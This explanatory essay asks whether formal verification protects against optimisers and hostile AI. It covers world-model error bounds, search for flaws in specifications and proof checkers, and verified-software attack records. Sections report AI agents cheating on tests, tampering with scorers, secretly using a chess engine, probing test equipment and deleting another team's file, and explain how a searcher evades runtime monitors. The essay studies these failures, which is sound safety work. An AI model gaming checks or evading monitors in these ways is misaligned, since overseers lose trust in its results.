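### Evidence that would settle the question

For accidents, the case for partial coverage is already good, because each guarantee lowers the risk independently. For attacks, the most important unknown is d, the share of the danger that moves to other systems. Investigators could learn about d by recording which model an attacker used and whether the attacker had first tried a better-guarded one. The South Korean case doesn't show whether the danger moved, since the attacker may have preferred a free Chinese tool from the start.

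Open-weight releases also provide natural experiments. Until November 2026, only closed models had the hacking abilities that AISI measured in Kimi K3.1 Pro. If attacks that need those abilities become much more common in the following months, the restrictions on closed models were probably holding attackers back until an open model caught up. If their number barely changes, attackers may lack something other than AI, such as money or a way to use what they steal. Defenses will also improve during that time, so researchers would need to compare similar targets with and without the improvements.

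The case for hardening depends on how quickly verified software spreads and whether it withstands attacks that succeed against ordinary software doing the same job. By the time ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, its cybersecurity projects should show whether AI can verify widely used systems at a reasonable cost. For source restriction, the most persuasive evidence would be a mass-produced chip that won't run unapproved code, even when a well-funded attacker has physical access to it. Governments would still have to get the chip into nearly every computer able to run a dangerous model.

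## Whether a proof holds when an optimiser searches for its errors

A verified system protects people from a hostile AI only if the AI can't find and use an error in the proof's assumptions. Accidents rarely trigger an unusual error, but an optimiser, meaning any process that searches many options for one that scores well, may trigger it every time, even if nobody intends harm.

### Error rates depend on the plan

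Dalrymple and colleagues give (1 − ε)ⁿ as a lower bound on the probability that a verified n-step plan is safe, where ε is the maximum probability that the world model is wrong at each step. If ε = 0.001, a 100-step plan has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe.

The bound comes from multiplying probabilities. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. The errors don't have to be independent, but ε has to bound the chance of error at each step given everything that has happened so far, under the policy that is actually running.

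Engineers can rarely measure that, but they can measure how often the model was wrong in the past, averaged over the situations that past operators created. Suppose the heated tank warms faster than its model allows only when it is nearly empty, and operators run it nearly empty for one second in a thousand. For those operators, 0.001 is a fair estimate of ε. Then suppose a planner searches records of past runs for the fastest way to heat the liquid. Small amounts heat fastest, so its schedule drains most of the tank first, and the model is then wrong at every step of heating. An engineer who still uses the old ε will calculate 90 per cent.

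Nobody designed this planner to overheat anything. It selects for speed, and the tank is fastest where the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it doesn't need to keep optimising once it has done so. The same idea can apply to the task. A planner that has to heat the liquid to 60°C within an hour can stop at the first schedule that works, while one that has to heat it as fast as possible keeps searching for more extreme schedules. Having a point at which to stop makes a planner less likely to come across an error by accident, but it doesn't prevent someone from searching for one deliberately.

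### Searching through a million plans

Suppose a gatekeeper accepts a huge number of plans, and one in a million is unsafe because of an error in the world model. An accepted plan picked at random is almost certainly safe.

Someone who can recognise the flaw can examine many plans and submit only an unsafe one. If each plan is chosen independently and is safe with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, the chance that N plans are all safe is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ, or about 37 per cent for a million plans.

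| Accepted plans examined | Chance of finding an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A search that examines a thousand plans a second gets through a million in 17 minutes. If the flaw were a thousand times rarer, the search would need less than 12 days for the same chance of finding it. Rarity protects well only when it is extreme, as with a 256-bit key. A capable searcher may also do much better than random sampling by working out from the design where a flaw is likely to be.

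The calculation assumes that the plans are independent, but a million small variations on one plan might all miss the flaw. It also assumes that the searcher can tell which plans are unsafe. Every accepted plan is safe in the verifier's model, so the searcher must know something about the real tank that the model leaves out. A more capable AI is more dangerous because it can examine more plans and may know more about the tank.

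### What soundness and monitoring add

If no accepted plan is unsafe, a searcher can examine any number of them without finding an unsafe one. A sound over-approximation ensures this because it includes everything the real tank can do. The argument from search therefore fails against a model that is actually sound.

But soundness is a claim about the actual tank, and random testing can't establish it. Suppose engineers run a million randomly chosen plans on real tanks without an accident. If one plan in a million is unsafe, the chance of seeing no accident was 37 per cent. Over three million runs, that chance falls to 5 per cent, but even three million clean runs would be very weak evidence against a flaw that affects one plan in 100 million. Someone able to examine a billion plans would probably find that flaw.

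Dalrymple and colleagues call a simpler description of a system a sound abstraction of a more detailed one if it allows everything to happen that the detailed one allows. Engineers can prove mathematically that an abstraction is sound, but somebody still has to compare the detailed description with the tank.

A runtime monitor catches only errors that show up in something it measures while there is still time to act. A searcher who knows how the monitor works can look for unsafe plans that it would miss. If the monitor would catch 99 per cent of the unsafe plans, one accepted plan in 100 million is unsafe and gets past it. Examining that many plans takes about 28 hours, compared with 17 minutes for the search without a monitor. The monitor is much more useful against a searcher who has to experiment on the real tank, because the first failed experiment may set off an alarm that ends the search.

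### Creatures that exploited their simulators

Optimisers found errors in models long before AI could reason about them. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps those that score best and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 cases in which such algorithms surprised the people running them, often by exploiting a mistake in a physics simulator.

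In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Some of the creatures meant to swim twitched small body parts quickly and moved through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps as if speed and force stayed constant during each one. This worked well for ordinary movement, but during fast movement the errors built up and gave the creatures energy from nowhere.

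The weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy should never change, shows how this can happen. For a weight of one unit at position x and speed v, the energy is E = ½v² + ½ω²x², where ω is larger the faster the spring vibrates. With steps of length h, the Euler method replaces x with x + hv and v with v − hω²x. Putting the new values into the formula for energy gives

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E.

The simulated spring therefore gains energy at every step. If hω is 0.01, it gains about 10 per cent over 1,000 steps, which someone watching might not notice. A spring that vibrates ten times as fast multiplies its energy by about 21,000 over the same number of steps. An error rate measured on slow creatures would be tiny, and it would be no use for predicting the errors in creatures that evolution had selected for speed.

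Other simulators failed in similar ways. In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. In another project, physicists used a search algorithm to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between them. The algorithm put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found a different violation of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

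These cases don't show how often optimisers exploit models, because people collected them for being surprising, and nobody claimed that the simulators were sound over-approximations. The cases are still good evidence that a model can be accurate in ordinary use and badly wrong about the designs a search selects. The algorithms exploited the simulators' errors using only random changes and a score, with no understanding of physics or programming.

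### Proofs of weak and empty statements

An optimiser can also exploit an error in the specification. One evolutionary program was meant to repair faulty sorting software, and its tests checked whether the output was in order. The program made the software return an empty list every time, since an empty list is never out of order. A formal specification that required only sorted output would have the same flaw, and the software would come with a valid proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the numbers that went in.

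AI models make mistakes of this kind when they write specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models turn programming problems into formal specifications, includes a problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even. This specification accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3, so a wrong program could pass verification.

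AI-written specifications seem to be too weak much more often than they are trivial. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model that wrote programs with specifications in Dafny. The specification was too weak in 60 of them, could not be verified in 51, and was trivial in only 4. Many of the weak specifications passed verification, and their weakness showed only when they were compared with a correct one. Newer models are better, but good specifications are still hard to produce. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI agent fixed 85.0 per cent of a set of real software problems unaided. Writing its own specification and proving its code against it did not help. When given a correct specification, it fixed between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent, depending on the verification tool. Less than half of that gain came from learning which functions to change.

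A proof can establish nothing because its assumptions contradict each other, and the contradiction can be easy to miss. If a theorem about the tank assumed both that the sensor errs by at most 1°C and that it errs by at least 2°C, anything would follow, including that the tank is safe at any temperature. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a real case from a project to formalise a reference work on mathematical functions. An AI-written statement about the zeros of certain integrals had passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original. A later review of the proof found that the statement's assumptions contradicted each other.

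The project now tests for this automatically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely reason is a contradiction in the assumptions.

That test wouldn't catch a statement that is merely too weak. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built one in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the new statement for every even target from 6 upwards. Six checkers accepted the proof, although 3 and 3 add up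 to only one of the 999,998 targets, which is 6. A person built this example, so it doesn't show how often AI systems make such mistakes, but it does show that adding more proof checkers doesn't help with them.

A reader can spot the trick in a one-line statement, but some statements are far longer. AI has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it was proved, since a garbled version would probably be false and therefore unprovable. A proof is much weaker evidence that a safety specification is right, because a specification that requires too little is easier to prove.

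### Flaws in proof checkers

Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every proof. On 25 July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, which allowed the proof to put something invalid in that part.

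The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated flaw. The proof exploited both flaws by using an expression that the kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Adding a second checker should make a bad proof much less likely to pass, but an optimiser can search for a proof that exploits a flaw in each. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. For two checkers that each accept one bad proof in a thousand, that is one in a million. This calculation applies only to proofs that were not chosen to pass the checkers.

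Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught every one. Independent checkers are therefore worth having, though they protect less well against a proof that someone has designed to fool all of them.

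Flaws outside the kernel also matter. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a flaw in the code that Lean uses to handle text, which made a meaningless proof of the theorem appear on screen with the marks of a checked one. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers have since fixed the problem.

So far this is evidence about what AI can do when people ask it to look for flaws. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

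### How often AI models cheat

AI agents exploit weaker checks without being asked to. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of each model's runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

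| Model | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

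Even the best score, 0.8 per cent, is high for a safety guarantee, since it would mean a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. An average can also hide a situation in which a model cheats nearly every time. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, that a test measured "your ability to play chess" and left a strong chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as requiring the model to rely on its own thinking, the model used the program in none of five games. The first instruction was arguably ambiguous, so some of what looks like cheating may come from a weak specification.

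Clearer instructions don't always work so well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 records audited. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment.

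All these tasks relied on instructions and ordinary scoring. A trusted proof kernel is much harder to cheat, as Dalrymple told ARIA, and it blocks most of the shortcuts in these studies. A model that would have gamed a test must instead find an error in the specification, the world model or the checker. The cheating rates are a reason to expect that some models will exploit such an error if they come across one.

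### When defenders search first

Defenders can run the same search before anyone relies on the system. Suppose a world model has 1,000 separate flaws, each affecting one accepted plan in a million, and the defenders examine ten million plans and fix every flaw they find. Each flaw has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missed, so the defenders have a 96 per cent chance of finding them all. But a flaw that affects only one plan in 100 million has a 90 per cent chance of being missed in the same search, and an attacker who can examine a billion plans will almost certainly find it. Searching first therefore helps most when the defenders can examine at least as many plans as the attackers.

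Researchers already do this for the tests they give AI agents. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past cases of cheating and built a tool, BenchJack, that audits tests for them. Specifications need similar checks, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends reviewing them carefully and fuzzing them, which means testing them on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Trying a few random pairs of numbers would soon have exposed the error in the specification that accepted 3 and 6.

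Lean is the most encouraging example. Its developers published a fix for the Collatz flaw within an hour of the report, and they also fixed the mistakes that OpenAI's system found. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved it consistent, which means that it can never accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), this rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but the compiler that turns it into a working program could still introduce some. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, with a proof that it follows the same method, because the same compiler bug is very unlikely to exist in both. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in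 November 2026.

Defenders of a proof checker can tell immediately when they have found a flaw, because the checker will have accepted a proof of a false statement. Defenders of the tank can't do this on a computer unless their simulator is more accurate than the world model. If both leave out the chemical reaction at 70°C, every accepted plan will look safe in both, and only experiments will reveal the problem. At an hour per plan, trying ten million plans on a thousand real tanks would take more than a year.

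## What attackers found in software and cryptography that had been proved secure

People have been attacking verified systems for years, and the record of those attacks is the best evidence so far of how proofs fail. A flaw can be in the proved part, in the specification or model behind the proof, or in code and hardware that were assumed to work correctly. Flaws in proved parts would count heavily against the whole approach. If all the flaws are outside the proved parts, the importance of the problem depends on how much attackers have left to search there.

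### What the seL4 proofs rule out

An attacker who controls an operating system's kernel controls every program that runs on it. The central proof for the seL4 microkernel shows that its C code does what its specification describes. The first version of that proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4. Later proofs extended it to the compiled program and to security properties, such as preventing one program from altering or reading another's data without permission.

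The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* lists errors that the proof excludes if its assumptions hold. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Others are memory leaks, arithmetic overflows and pointers to the wrong kind of data. Many attacks on ordinary operating systems exploit such errors.

The guarantee covers only certain single-core configurations, meaning builds of seL4 for a particular processor with particular options. Every user of seL4 has to trust its assembly code, its startup code and the hardware, but the guarantee also depends on other assumptions. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel, so seL4's list of assumptions requires that they be absent or work correctly. The list also requires that the kernel manage the processor's cache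 (a small, fast memory) correctly, which became important in 2026.

The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* says specialists can claim that seL4 has zero bugs, meaning that its code matches its specification, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It says ordinary users could still encounter bugs, because the hardware may be faulty or an assumption may be false.

### Red teams against a drone and a helicopter

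The American defence research agency DARPA hired professional attackers to test seL4 and other verified software in its HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that this "red team" had six weeks, all the source code and all the design documents. DARPA allowed only remote attacks and assumed that the hardware worked.

The red team first attacked the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. The team connected to a quadcopter in flight, stopped it from responding to its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over flying the aircraft.

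Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They proved that the code had no memory errors, discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually deliver every valid message it received to the motor controller. Someone could still jam the radio and block all messages. The red team tried to break in for six weeks and failed.

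The second phase added Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Its designers, like the quadcopter's, used seL4 to divide a computer into two partitions. One ran the verified, security-critical code, and the other ran Linux and unverified camera software, since few designers can replace all their existing software. This time DARPA gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. After six weeks they had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted either vehicle's flight. In one test they destroyed the quadcopter's camera software while it was flying, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

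By the end of the third phase, the helicopter also had a verified monitor that kept it inside a permitted area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it appears, because the original quadcopter had no security at all, and requiring credentials would have stopped the first attack. The partition test is better evidence, since the attackers started inside a partition that the seL4 proof is supposed to guarantee they can't escape. But DARPA ran no parallel test with an unverified kernel, which might also have survived six weeks.

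Three clean tests (two of the quadcopter and one of the helicopter) are also weak evidence on their own. Even if they were independent, they would rule out only attacker success rates above 63 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results are convincing mainly because they agree with a proof that had already excluded a breakout. They also match the outcome of a public challenge at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, where DARPA invited people to steal a drone and, according to Heiser, nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

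### Random programs for a verified compiler

A computer can generate tests for years, which is longer than a red team has. CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor, and it comes with a proof that its translation preserves the code's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the verified compiler CompCert with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of code whose behavior the C standard leaves undefined. It also has to avoid programs whose results depend on any of 52 other behaviors where the standard allows the compiler a choice.

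Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, miscompiled a function that returns the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1, but the compiled version returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the part of the compiler that reads the programmer's code (the front end), which the proof did not cover at the time.

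Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has room only for a 16-bit number, which can't be lower than −32,768. The model left out this limit because its author expected the assembler, the program that runs next, to reject oversized numbers. It did, so nobody would have run the faulty code.

Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in CompCert's optimising stages, which its developers had proved correct. Csmith was most successful in the same stages of other compilers, where it found 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong code, after six years of processor time.

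The testers also found a handful of crashes in CompCert. Later versions crashed too. A comment on Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, describes missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error after its developers added 64-bit integers. Such crashes are a nuisance, but they don't contradict the theorem, which covers only programs that CompCert finishes translating.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

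Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that had machine-checked proofs. The prototypes keep copies of data on several servers, which have to agree even when some crash and messages go missing, and the protocols for this are hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, exposed the servers to network and disk faults, and checked for bugs known from similar systems.

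"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

Many of the shim bugs came from assuming that networks and machines were more reliable than they are. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them, so a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi's servers erased their old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost both. Another Verdi bug could have helped an attacker. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, so a client could make one request count as several by putting those characters in its data.

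The specification bugs did no immediate damage, but they would have allowed a bad program to pass verification. Users expect a request to take effect exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's code ensured this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the protection off, and the altered program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this property.

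The worst tool bug was in a program that read the verifier's reports. It stopped reading after the first message, so if the proof engine crashed, it missed the second message and reported success. When this happened, even a program that asserted something false would pass verification. This could happen in practice because IronFleet shipped with mismatched software libraries that made the proof engine crash.

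Fonseca and colleagues searched the three verified systems for more than eight months and found no errors in how the systems implemented their protocols. In one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 such errors. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But all four unverified systems had at least one such error that year, so finding none in the verified systems is impressive.

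### Where the flaws were

The seL4 developers' security notices show a similar pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists security fixes only for parts or configurations of the kernel without proofs. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a crash bug that had been present since version 4 but affected only unverified builds for x86 processors.

In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) described three security flaws in the seL4 kernel, two of which affected verified configurations. In the more serious one, a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel didn't check for this. The flaw affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm processors. The proof had assumed that cache operations could not disturb the kernel. The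 other flaw let one program overwrite a value that another was about to read from the processor. The proof didn't rule this out because it assumes, without verifying, that the kernel switches between programs correctly.

Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification ruled out kernel crashes. The article lists the proof's assumptions, but a reader who remembered only the claim about crashes would have been wrong about those Arm systems.

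Engineers found some of the problems fixed in version 16 by extending the proofs to new configurations. Trying to prove code correct is a way of finding bugs, since the proof fails where the code is wrong.

Counted by location, the flaws in all these systems look like this. The CompCert row leaves out the crashes.

| Verified system | Proved part | Specification, model or assumption | Unproved code and tools |
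|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| seL4 security fixes, July 2026 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One of the zeros is debatable. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed the leading server. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a bug in the shim layer because the proof didn't cover memory use, but a customer affected by the crash might count it as a bug in the verified code.

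The zeros occurred because a proved part can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and somebody makes a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. Such mistakes rarely coincide by accident, but Fonseca and colleagues note that the tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary. An untrusted AI that writes both the code and the proof would be in that position.

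### AI bug-finders and verified code

There is still little public evidence about how well AI finds flaws in verified software. OpenAI's security system found mistakes in the Lean proof checker in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that version 17 of seL4, a verified kernel, followed an audit of unverified configurations and of the unproved code in verified ones. The foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems but didn't explain how Anthropic had found them, so it is unclear how much of the work a model did.

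The audit concentrated on code outside the proofs, so it can't show that the proved code would survive a similar search. It does suggest that a sensible attacker would look in the code outside the proofs.

The code that seL4 users must trust is small, at roughly 340 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of startup code. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean two to five bugs in that code and 20,000 to 60,000 in an ordinary operating system with 20 million lines. The rule is crude, and experts have reviewed seL4's trusted code with unusual care. Still, a defender could plausibly search all of that code, which is impossible for a system of 20 million lines.

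A short list of assumptions is also useful to attackers. seL4's developers searched first and fixed the flaws they found, apparently before anyone exploited them. Hardware faults such as Rowhammer, in which reading memory very rapidly can change neighbouring data, are harder to fix this way.

### What a security reduction proves

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure with a security reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem people believe is hard.

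Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has one of the simplest reductions. The public key is N, the product of two secret primes. A sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N. To read the message, someone has to find a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy for anyone who knows the primes.

Suppose an attacker has a program that finds these square roots without the primes. Anyone could use it to factor N as follows:

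1. Choose a random number r and compute s, the remainder of r² after division by N.
2. Give s to the program, which returns a square root t.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of r − t and N.

A number like s normally has four square roots in this arithmetic: r, −r and two others. The program receives only s, which could have come from any of the four, so half the time it returns a root other than r or −r. In that case N divides (r − t)(r + t) but divides neither factor alone, and step 3 gives one of the secret primes.

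With N = 77 and r = 10, for example, s is 23. If the program returns 45, the difference between 45 and r is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. On average the program has to run twice, so breaking Rabin's scheme is about as hard as factoring.

The same steps show why a proof must state which class of adversaries it covers. The reduction covers attackers who see only the public key and encrypted messages. If the owner's computer decrypts whatever strangers send and returns the result, a stranger can use that computer as the program in step 2 to factor N.

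### Losing a factor of a trillion

Many reductions are far less efficient than Rabin's. Suppose an attack on a scheme takes T steps, and the reduction needs L × T steps to turn it into a solution to the hard problem. If nobody can solve the problem in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps, then L × T is at least 2¹²⁸, and so

T ≥ 2¹²⁸ / L.

If L is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, the proof guarantees that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. This guarantees only 88-bit security, although the underlying problem has 128-bit hardness.

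A loss like this can come from guessing. Suppose an attacker can forge a signature on one of 2⁴⁰ possible messages, and the reduction works only if the hard problem was planted in that message beforehand. A guess at the message will be right about once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, so the reduction has to run the attack about that many times.

A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only about ten years for 2⁸⁸. The best known attack may still take 2¹²⁸ steps, but the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸. To get a full 128-bit guarantee, the designer would have to start from a problem that takes 2¹⁶⁸ steps, which usually means longer keys and slower software. Designers often choose key lengths as if the reduction lost nothing, so the proof behind a "provably secure" system can guarantee far fewer bits of security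 than advertised.

### A secure Wi-Fi handshake that leaked messages

In 2005 Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved the security of the handshake in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for years. In this handshake, a phone and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The proof showed that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner.

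Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which became known as KRACK. A phone installs the key when it receives the third message and starts counting the packets it sends. The cipher mixes the key with the packet number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the packet bit by bit. The phone must never reuse a packet number with the same key, because the stream would repeat.

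Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it hears no reply. An attacker could hold back the reply. The phone then received the third message again, installed the same key again and restarted its count. If p₁ and p₂ are two packets encrypted with the same stream, and ⊕ is the operation that combines them, then

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The secret stream cancels out. Someone who can guess the first packet, which is often routine, can then read the second.

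Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack did not contradict the proof, because the key remained secret and both partners were genuine. But the model left out the installation of the key, so the proof could not cover a device installing the same key twice. Every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack.

Manufacturers fixed the problem with a software update that stops a device from restarting its count. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, which used a much more detailed model and proved that the repaired protocol resists such attacks. This improved proof came three years after the attack and 15 years after the first proof.

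### SIKE and the problem that was not hard

KRACK exploited a gap in the model and left the underlying mathematics alone. In the case of SIKE, the mathematics failed.

SIKE was designed to let two computers agree on a key that would stay secret even from an eavesdropper with a quantum computer. Its designers proved that breaking it would require solving a problem about isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the idea in 2011, and by July 2022 SIKE had reached the fourth round of the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency.

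At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed size in about an hour on a single processor core. The scheme hides a map between two curves but publishes where the map sends certain points. Castryck and Decru combined that information with a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997. Finding the map without it still seems hard.

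SIKE's security reduction is still correct after the attack. It showed that anyone who broke SIKE could solve the isogeny problem, but this no longer protects SIKE because the problem is easy. Few people had the right background to find the attack, and its key theorem came from a different part of mathematics, so eleven years without a successful attack was weaker evidence of security than it had seemed. An AI that knows most of the mathematical literature may be especially good at making such connections.

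### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI was finding attacks on cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that Claude Mythos Preview found. One significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate signature scheme for protection against quantum computers. The other speeds up an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the reduced version had seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten, and the research on HAWK took about 60 hours. Neither attack affected a system in use.

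Some attacks are much easier to check than others. As Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the key. The faster attack on AES is still far too slow to run. A Lean proof can help confirm it, but experts then have to check that the theorem states the intended claim.

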